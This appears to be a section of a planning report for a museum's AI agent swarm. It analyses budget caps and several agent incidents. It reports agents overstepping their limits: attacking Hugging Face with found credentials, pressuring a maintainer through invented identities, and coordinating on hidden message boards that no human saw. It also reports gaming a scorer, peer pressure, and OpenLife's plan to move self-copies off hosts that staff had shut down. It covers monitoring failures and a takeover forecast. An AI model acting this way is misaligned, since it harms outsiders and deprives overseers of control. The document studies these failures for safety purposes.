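In a swarm of 50 agents, a cap on each agent stops a single runaway and leaves the other 49 working. It doesn't limit the total if agents can create more agents, and it isn't triggered if all 50 spend four times as much as usual in a day but stay within their limits.

A cap on the whole group does limit the total, but a few busy agents can use it up, and every agent then stops at once. It also gives each agent less as the group grows. *PACE* (2026) has a formula for this. If K agents share B tokens over T rounds, and instructions and message history take up C tokens per agent, each call has

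(B − KC)/(KT)

tokens left for actual work. With B = 1 million, C = 20,000 and T = 10, ten agents get 8,000 tokens per call and 50 agents get none. In practice C would grow with the number of agents too, since each has more messages to read.

Agents that share a budget can also overspend it by checking the balance at the same time. Suppose $10 remains and 50 agents each check the balance before making a $1 call. If all of them check before any payment registers, all 50 calls go ahead and the group overspends by $40. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the program let only one agent at a time check and deduct, they overspent in none of 30. Khan also collected 63 budget overruns from public reports about 21 agent frameworks. Eleven of the overruns involved this fault. Others came from loops that retried a failed call, at a few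 cents a time, until the bill reached thousands of dollars. The collection shows that such overruns recur, but not how common they are.

### How often to check

Any cap that software checks only at intervals can fail by a predictable amount. If the swarm spends r tokens an hour and a program compares the total with the cap every Δ hours, spending can pass the cap just after one check and continue until the next. The overspend can then reach almost

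r × Δ.

If 50 agents use 2 million tokens an hour and the program checks their usage every six hours, they can use 12 million tokens between checks. For the swarm of 500 agents, the figure is 1.2 billion. Checking every minute cuts the figure for 50 agents to about 33,000. To stay below a hard limit B, the program has to stop the swarm at B − rΔ, where r is the rate of use and Δ is the time between checks plus any delay before the provider reports usage. r should be the highest rate the swarm could reach, because spending is likely to be rising in the interval when the swarm reaches its limit.

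The safest method is to set aside the estimated cost before each call, refuse the call if there isn't enough money left, and return whatever the call didn't use. The estimates have to be cautious, but Khan's default method set aside four to six times the real cost, so a swarm could stop with most of its money unspent. Some models also bill for hidden reasoning that the caller can't reliably limit in advance. For these, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

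### Refills and new agents

A budget that refills every day limits the rate of spending but not the total. It can also synchronise the swarm, since agents that ran out in the evening all start again at midnight. A fixed budget limits the total, but agents may spend it in the first hour, and when it runs out, useful work stops along with waste. When 45 of Anthropic's agents searched software for security flaws, they kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, so any earlier cut-off would have missed some. An operator can combine the two by giving agents a daily allowance that draws on a fixed total.

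The most important limit is on creating new agents, because it affects all the others. If each of the museum's 50 agents and their copies made one copy a week, there would be 800 agents after four weeks, and together they would read about 511 million tokens an hour instead of 2 million. When Masumori and Ikegami let agents reproduce freely, the population grew exponentially, and the cost forced them to run that experiment with a single cheap model. They later capped the population at 60.

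If the museum does allow new agents, each should count towards a fixed maximum and receive part of its parent's budget, so that adding agents doesn't increase the total the swarm can spend.

| Kind of cap | How it fails | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stated only in the prompt | Agents exceed it | Spending far above the stated figure, with no error message |
| Per agent | The number of agents rises, or all of them speed up | Every agent is within its limit while the total climbs |
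| Whole group | A few agents use it up, or simultaneous calls overshoot it | All agents stop at once, and the final total may exceed the cap |
| Refillable | Spending continues indefinitely | A burst after each refill and a total that never levels off |
| Final | Agents spend it too early | Silence, which staff may mistake for a calm swarm |
| Tokens only | Scripts use networks and disks without calling the model | A low bill while a server slows down or a mailbox fills |
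| Number of agents | Existing agents start background programs instead | A steady count of agents but a growing list of processes |

For its first open trial, the museum might forbid new agents and cap the group at 5 million tokens an hour, two and a half times the expected usage. It could cap each agent at 200,000 an hour, five times its expected share. Because the individual caps add up to 10 million, the group cap would limit a speedup across the whole swarm, while the individual caps would limit a single runaway agent. The provider could also enforce a fixed total for the trial on an account used for nothing else, which would still apply if the museum's own software failed.

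## Releasing agents onto the open internet

Spending caps don't determine what agents may do once they meet strangers, scams and other people's agents. Few operators have deliberately released a group of agents onto the open internet and published what happened, and OpenLife is the clearest case so far.

### Six agents without a task

Masumori and colleagues started the project in late March 2026 with six agents. The agents sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one named "me" on GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on Gemma 4, a smaller model that the team hosted locally. Each agent started with $600 and had to earn more before the money ran out. None did, so from 9 May the team kept them running on an allowance of $15 a day.

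In late April, before the steep rise in self-initiated activity, the team deleted two of OpenClaw's default instructions. One told each agent not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking", and the other told it to stay silent when nobody addressed it. The team also relabelled the speakers in the agent's old conversations, changing "Assistant" to "Self" and "User" to "Other".

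The team counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. This makes agents in a quiet channel look more spontaneous. If an agent posted once an hour on a timer and never read anything, most of its posts would count as reactions in a busy channel but as spontaneous in a quiet one. The measure may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high after the switch to $15 a day, when the number of messages fell. It is a poor explanation for the jump in late April, because the agents became more active then.

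With no task, the agents made things. uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, liv made animations from text characters, and sami wrote a blog, essays and a small game. Their early mass posting drew little response, so they wrote less and looked for places where their work fitted better. Around day 79, sami offered a short book of 20 of its essays for sale. Six days later a stranger bought it for $5, enough to cover eight hours of the daily allowance.

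It was the first income any of the agents had earned without help. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the phone-number checks and puzzles used to keep programs out of websites. They also found that models that are good at solving problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. Stronger models might do better at this, but the museum should not plan on agents covering their own costs.

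### Roles, identity checks and a plan for copies

The six agents settled into different positions in their chat. The others addressed sami most often, liv addressed the others most often, and nyx stayed at the edge of the conversation. Some of this may have simple explanations, since sami was there first and nyx ran on the only small local model.

To see whether the agents were growing apart, the team converted their texts into points, placed so that texts with similar content lie close together. For each text, let a be the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and b the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. The score

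(b − a)/max(a, b)

is close to 1 when each agent's writing forms a cluster of its own, and close to 0 when the agents' texts overlap. For text that the agents produced without an incoming message, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May and then stayed well above its starting level. In the shared chat it stayed near zero throughout.

The agents had therefore developed separate concerns but sounded alike in conversation, so an operator who read only the chat would have missed the difference. As Masumori and colleagues point out, the score reflects subject matter more than character, and an agent that composes every day will differ from one that writes essays. Differences between the agents' models may also have contributed to the result. Comparing only sami and uro, which shared a model, would remove that explanation.

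The agents also built institutions. After liv had run a stranger's command, they began to record how far they trusted each contact, and when one of them exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the rest received a warning. They then took up a harder problem, which was how to tell an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model by hand and passes the result off as an agent's. sami proposed three proofs, and the others adopted them:

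- a credential obtained by getting through a login barrier without help
- an unbroken record of running on its own budget
- signatures from established agents that recognise it as a continuing peer

Each agent signs a hash of another agent's memory files, a short code that changes whenever the files change. A series of these signatures is good evidence that an agent's memory has been continuous, but weak evidence that the agent is autonomous, because a person could steer an agent whose memory is continuous.

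The agents' scheme for moving an encrypted copy off a dead host deserves more attention from operators, because a machine that staff have deliberately switched off looks the same to the other agents as one that has crashed. The team reports no case in which a copy moved.

Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation and no attempt to seize resources, but these findings call for caution, partly because of the containment. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added features the agents asked for, so the system changed throughout the run. The agents could read about the project online, and several discussed the research, so some of their reflections on being alive may repeat what they had read about themselves.

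### Moltbook

The problem that sami's proofs were meant to solve had already spoiled a much larger experiment, Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and that by 31 January they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. News reports said that agents had become conscious, declared humanity obsolete, invented a secret language and founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

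The site was open to people as well as agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database unprotected and learned from the data that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots showed posts that were linked to human marketing accounts or had never existed on the site.

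The agents also showed little of the social behavior claimed for them. Li drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had commented on a post by the second. Only 742 of the 68,207 links were between agents that had commented on each other's posts, a reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. Nearly 94% of comments answered a post directly, so agents rarely replied to one another's comments.

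The 1.09% figure probably understates how much ordinary agents engaged with each other. An exchange under a single post doesn't count as a returned link. Four accounts also wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Each time such a script comments on a new stranger's post, it adds a one-way link.

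### Reading a rhythm

Li tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. Moltbook's instructions told an agent to visit at most once every four hours. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it whenever the mood strikes should break the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ/μ,

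where μ is the average interval between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. If five intervals last 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the average is 4 and the CoV is about 0.16. If they last 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4, but the CoV is 1.5. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then used keywords to find the first post on each of six viral themes. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular posting rhythms. An agent in the middle range wrote the first anti-human post. Li could not classify the accounts that wrote the first posts about a secret language and about "my human", a phrase that echoed Moltbook's instructions.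 No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral episodes were overwhelmingly the work of people. The six themes do not include claims that the agents had formed governments, so the study leaves those claims open.

The method can mislabel an agent that nobody touches. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time. Its intervals are then multiples of four hours, and over a long run

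CoV = √(1 − q).

An agent that posts on half its wakings has a CoV of 0.71 and falls in the middle group. It counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings, even though its instructions let it choose whether to post.

A gap in the record distorts the CoV more. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in early February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours during the fourteen-day study, except during this outage, would have 72 intervals of 4 hours and one of 48. Its CoV would be 1.1, which Li's thresholds classify as human-influenced. Excluding the 48-hour interval would fix this, but the calculation Li describes in the first version of the paper (7 February) uses all of an agent's posts.

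Human-prompted posts can also be mistaken for autonomous ones, since a person can schedule prompts every four hours. An irregular rhythm doesn't show who wrote the words, because somebody may have dictated a post about consciousness or merely told the agent to post something.

Li had no set of posts known to come from people, so the outage is the main check on the method. The restart cancelled every agent's login, and Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-run agents came back first. But an agent that was active before the outage and again straight after it has a long gap in its record, which raises its CoV regardless of who runs it. The 36.9% also appears to come from the paper's first version, whereas the final classification puts the overall share at 54.8%. Li also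 reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to timer-driven agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

The results were also unstable. Between the versions of 7 and 12 February, Li lengthened the study and raised the minimum number of posts from three to five, and the autonomous share fell from 26.5% to 15.3%. Irregular posting was associated with promotional content and with owners who had no followers in the first version, but Li found no significant association with either in the second.

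Even if every label were right, the finding about the viral themes would be weak, because Li could classify the first author for only four of them. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous and chance decides who posts first, the probability that none of the four first authors is autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

Li adds that most of the themes faded after the restart, when people had to reconnect their agents. Posts about "my human" fell by a factor of 3.9, more than those about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, although Li attributes that phrase to the site's instructions. Themes can also fade as their novelty wears off.

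Li is probably right that people were behind much of what went viral, though Stewart's screenshots and the unprotected database are better evidence of this than the posting rhythms. Nobody can now fill the gaps in the record. An operator who wants to know afterwards which posts people prompted has to log every human instruction from the first day.

### Telling emergence from its rivals

A striking pattern in a released swarm may come from the agents' interaction, their standing text, their training or someone's interference. Any of these could produce the same post, so reading it more closely won't show which one did. Staff can test each possible cause by changing it alone and checking whether the pattern persists.

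| Possible cause | What staff change | What they should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Run the same agents with no access to one another's output | The pattern disappears |
| Standing text | Reword the instructions, including those that a website supplies | The pattern changes with the wording |
| Training | Give the same situation to fresh, separate copies, then to another maker's model | Separate copies produce the pattern, and the other model may not |
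| Interference | Block messages from people, or mark every one in the log | The pattern stops, or always begins just after a person's message |

A pattern can have several causes at once. For example, a person might write the founding post of a religion, models that have read a great deal about sects might elaborate it, and an instruction to be sociable might bring in replies. Removing any one of these causes would weaken the pattern, so it would make little sense to single one out as the real cause. The museum could adopt a strict rule and call a pattern emergent only if it vanishes when the agents lose contact, survives a rewording, and appears without any prompting from people. This rule would exclude some emergent patterns but admit few that are not emergent.

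Such comparisons are hard on the open internet because nobody can rerun April 2026 with the old instructions in place. Staff can partly work around this by changing the agents at different times. OpenLife's team could have rewritten the instructions for two agents in the first week, two in the second and two in the third. If each pair had become more active just after its own change, the new wording would have been the likely cause. If all six had become more active in the first week, the first pair might have prompted the others, or something outside might have affected them all.

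Staff can also save the agents' files every day and start copies from them in a closed world with no people. If the copies invent signatures for one another's memories again, the case for emergence is much stronger. If they do so in only one run out of ten, that would suggest that an accident of the original history mattered.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, came close to giving agents with internet access a goal that they couldn't reach by honest means, which nobody did in OpenLife. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It set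 the goal and could stop the agents, but nobody approved their actions or watched them live.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer refused its malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

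Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If the museum made 50 independent runs with the same risk, the chance of at least one such incident would be

1 − (112/122)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99.

That figure is alarming but nearly useless, because it averages over very different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs of Anthropic's own model were affected, which leaves one affected run for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models.

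| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Chance of at least one in 50 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 77% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 97% |

The last range is wide because 44 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 6.6%. Models also appear to differ greatly in later replays. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the worst run from a point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, so it does not conflict with the nine runs in 43.

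The runs were also atypical. The task was to break into something, the filters were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. A museum agent that corrects dates has far less reason to deceive anyone. But it might work for months, whereas each of AISI's runs was a single attempt at one challenge.

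The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. AISI had isolated the runs from its other systems, but agents could still pass information between runs through the internet. When runs affect each other, the same average rate can produce fewer but larger incidents. At a rate of 8.2%, a batch of 50 runs contains 4.1 affected runs on average. If affected runs always came in groups of ten, only 41% of batches would contain any, but each of those would contain ten.

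The agents' belief that they were in a simulation may not fully explain their behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Telling agents that the people they meet are real is therefore a weak safeguard, and so is interviewing them before release, even if they give all the right answers.

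OpenLife ran for twelve weeks without observed escalation, while AISI's agents were deceiving strangers within days. The models and safeguards also differed, so it is unclear how much the goal contributed. Still, the museum has some reason to worry more about agents with a difficult task and no acceptable way to finish it than about agents with nothing to do. The museum could tell its agents that reporting failure is a good outcome, and test in a closed world whether they report it.

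### What the agents may touch, and whom they must tell

An operator must first decide whether the agents may only read the internet or also write to it. With read-only access, the museum would learn how news and strangers' texts change its agents, but not how strangers respond to them. Software has to enforce the restriction. AISI gave its agents internet access for downloads, and they used the same connection to contact people. The museum could have a separate program fetch pages from an approved list and refuse every other request. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) likewise says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave.

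Reading is also risky. Li cites a count by the Simula Research Laboratory, which found text designed to hijack other agents in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen items would have had a 93% chance (1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰) of meeting at least one such text. Even an agent with read-only access to the internet can copy the instruction into the shared folder, where agents with more powers may read it, so the museum should not let reading agents share a store with agents that can send email.

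Write access can begin with one action, such as posting comments, on one site whose owner has agreed. The museum can allow editing later but continue to prohibit buying, installing and deleting. The order matters because people can ignore a bad comment, whereas malicious code that a maintainer accepts may run on thousands of machines.

The next choice is whether to give the agents their own accounts. Without them, staff must approve and publish each post, which makes the trial slower but safer. If the agents do have accounts, staff should create them, as OpenLife's team did, and software should block the agents from opening more. With one account per agent, a site owner can ban one agent without banning the rest, and staff know which accounts to close when the trial ends. After its incident, AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there and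 notify the people it had contacted. Staff should also keep the passwords out of the agents' reach so that agents can't hand accounts to each other.

Each account's profile could disclose that an AI agent runs it, name the museum, and give an address where a person can ask it to stop. Messages should include the same information, because many recipients never open a profile and another agent may read only the message. The scientific objection to disclosure is that it changes how people behave. They may ignore the agent or try to provoke it, and the museum will learn less about ordinary reactions. The museum could measure this effect by hiding the label from half the strangers, but that would deceive people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, so it should first get approval from an ethics committee.

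Disclosure also makes interference more likely, since anyone who knows about the trial can send the agents suggestions. The museum can accept this if it records every incoming message, with its sender and time, in a log that the agents cannot edit. If a religion later appears in the catalogue, staff can check whether someone suggested it.

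## How OpenAI's agents organised without permission in July 2026

OpenAI had given a task to each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Although OpenAI did not deliberately release them, the case matters to anyone planning a release because it shows a large group escaping central control in practice. OpenAI nominally kept the power to watch and stop the agents, but its staff did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

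The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, based it on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the data. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved.

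On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server. Because they all used the same server, an agent could see traces of what others had installed and leave text there for them to find, although nobody had intended the server for communication.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

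Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so much of what the agents did next was an unnecessary attempt to get past one.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours. They gained administrator rights over parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

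METR found that most of the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked than in answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it among their reasons, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main reason for roughly 60, and solutions or records for 30, although METR did not check these classifications closely.

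At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

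According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### How the group worked

Agents first used the board to ask for help, but messages sharing information or ideas soon outnumbered questions and requests by almost two to one. Agents with the same task formed teams. Others passed on their notes when their runs were about to end, so the group kept findings that a single agent would have lost.

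One such handover made a new agent a coordinator. It arrived ten hours after the first message, with the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The coordinator then sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

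The group did not depend on this coordinator for long. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. Stopping the coordinator on the third day would probably not have stopped the swarm.

The agents also made rules for their shared tools. An agent could own a file or a job, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner was not responding. Only the owner was supposed to write the file, but another agent had a copy. That agent looked up how long somebody had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent.

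Some conventions spread by copying. On 9 July, an agent announced a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. The next day, a third agent examined one of these mailboxes and made its own. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, much as OpenLife's agents had signed one another's memories. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

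### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. When one agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The hesitant agent seems to have gone ahead. A different volunteer's transcript ends right after its experiment, and within minutes the others were telling everyone not to repeat the experiment.

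METR calls this altruism towards peers and reports no free riding, meaning that it found no agents using the others' work without contributing. That may be too generous, because many volunteers already believed they would fail their own task and, by their own reckoning, gave up little. One agent with more to lose invented one of these experiments and set it up in its own run, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group.

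### Peer pressure and refusals

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

After an agent confirmed the first break-in, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. This resembles the cascades in Granovetter's model, and peers' conduct probably played some part. It's unclear from these figures how much, because agents learned that others were joining at the same time as they learned that the attack worked. An agent that ignored its peers might still have joined once success looked likely.

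Few agents refused. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using credentials it had no right to but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third could send email from a stranger's account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a real person). The agent that vetoed the email appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and carried out the first break-in.

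No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. None looked for a way to report. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as an authority that could approve or forbid an action.

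### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that worked persistently for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. A task from that set was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

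(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Part of this difference may arise because agents work longer on difficult tasks, not because the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

The agents of 8 July may have been repeating something that their research model had learned in training. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During training, agents sometimes left notes on shared systems, other agents found them, and the rewards reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Part of the training also took place while an earlier message board was in use.

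OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents ran without the filters that block hacking in its products, without the usual instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

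These results come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and they may not apply to a group. If 100 times fewer agents had attacked, the seven would have done less damage than the 700 did and spread their findings less widely. They might still have got in, because finding the credentials took only one agent, and so did the first break-in.

### What OpenAI's staff missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline shows that the warnings began early.

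| Date | What agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | Did not yet know |
| 26 May | Used the software server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Traced the activity to the run and its improvised message board, but advised that it need not stop |
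| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software server until it failed | Found that agents had gained administrator rights, and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | Lost their old messages when staff replaced the server | Blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

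On 27 June, people at OpenAI knew about a message board and could have stopped the run. But OpenAI says that when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Part of the failure was therefore organisational. Staff repaired the server without addressing why the agents had misused it, and a new board appeared two days after the old one disappeared.

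OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is credible for a repeat of the incident, because the company now knows what to look for, but it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a swarm that behaves differently.

### How far to trust the evidence

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so they could not question it or rerun the events with one cause removed.

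The investigators first took the coordinator's name for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. Until then, their transcripts had covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set was much more complete. When METR traced 100 random messages, it found a probable author in the transcripts for 99 of them.

No team could have read all of this in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive action without making the deception clear. METR cannot rule out that the agents doing the analysis misled it on purpose. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as tests.

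Evidence beyond this analysis also supports the broad outline. Hugging Face saw the attack from its own side, and credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. The claims about motives are much less well supported.

There are also reasons to doubt the investigation's independence. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. At OpenAI's request, the scope included whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

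None of this shows that a finding is false, and the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. The restricted scope is a bigger problem, because it left OpenAI to report on its own conduct. A commenter on Newport's essay, discussed below, suspects that staff foresaw the behaviour and deliberately tested for it, but offers no evidence. The failure to act on the June alert looks more like an ordinary mistake. An outside investigation with access to staff messages could settle the question.

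### A takeover warning or a software failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident a major warning, though she is speaking for herself and not for METR. She compares it with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual agents. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from that earlier cheating to a full AI takeover.

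She thinks that by about early 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the group controlled the development of later models.

Nobody has a scale for measuring "half way", and each step in this forecast depends on the one before. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about deceiving humans. Cotra replies that they could easily have deceived people if people had been the obstacle, which is plausible but untested.

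One later event does support her concern. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. A swarm can evidently build on the work of one that has stopped. The event does not show that either group had any goal beyond succeeding in its tests.

Newport, a computer scientist, objects to this kind of language in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. He argues that companies are to blame for the damage because they chose to connect unreliable programs to powerful tools and leave them unsupervised. He wants the companies to stop such experiments and wants regulators to hold them strictly liable.

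Newport first explained the swarm as a way of managing long prompts, in which one program hands parts of its job to others. On 1 September, he added a correction saying that METR's details implied many hundreds of independent programs. The correction invalidates his reassuring explanation but doesn't affect his other arguments.

His best argument is that the agents' written reasoning is weak evidence of their motives. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Models have also learned from many stories about rebellious machines, so an agent that wrote about sacrificing itself for the collective may have been imitating one. This weakens any claim that the agents were altruistic or excited. It does much less to weaken the evidence of an attack, because the agents' messages and their access to other people's systems are on record, whatever their motives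 were.

Newport also compares a long run to a game of telephone, in which the original goal comes out garbled. Some commenters replied that these agents had skilfully pursued a few technical aims for days. One defended the language of goals and beliefs as useful for making testable predictions. For example, if the agents had not "believed" that the scorer would check their methods, they would probably have submitted their answers and skipped much of the rest.

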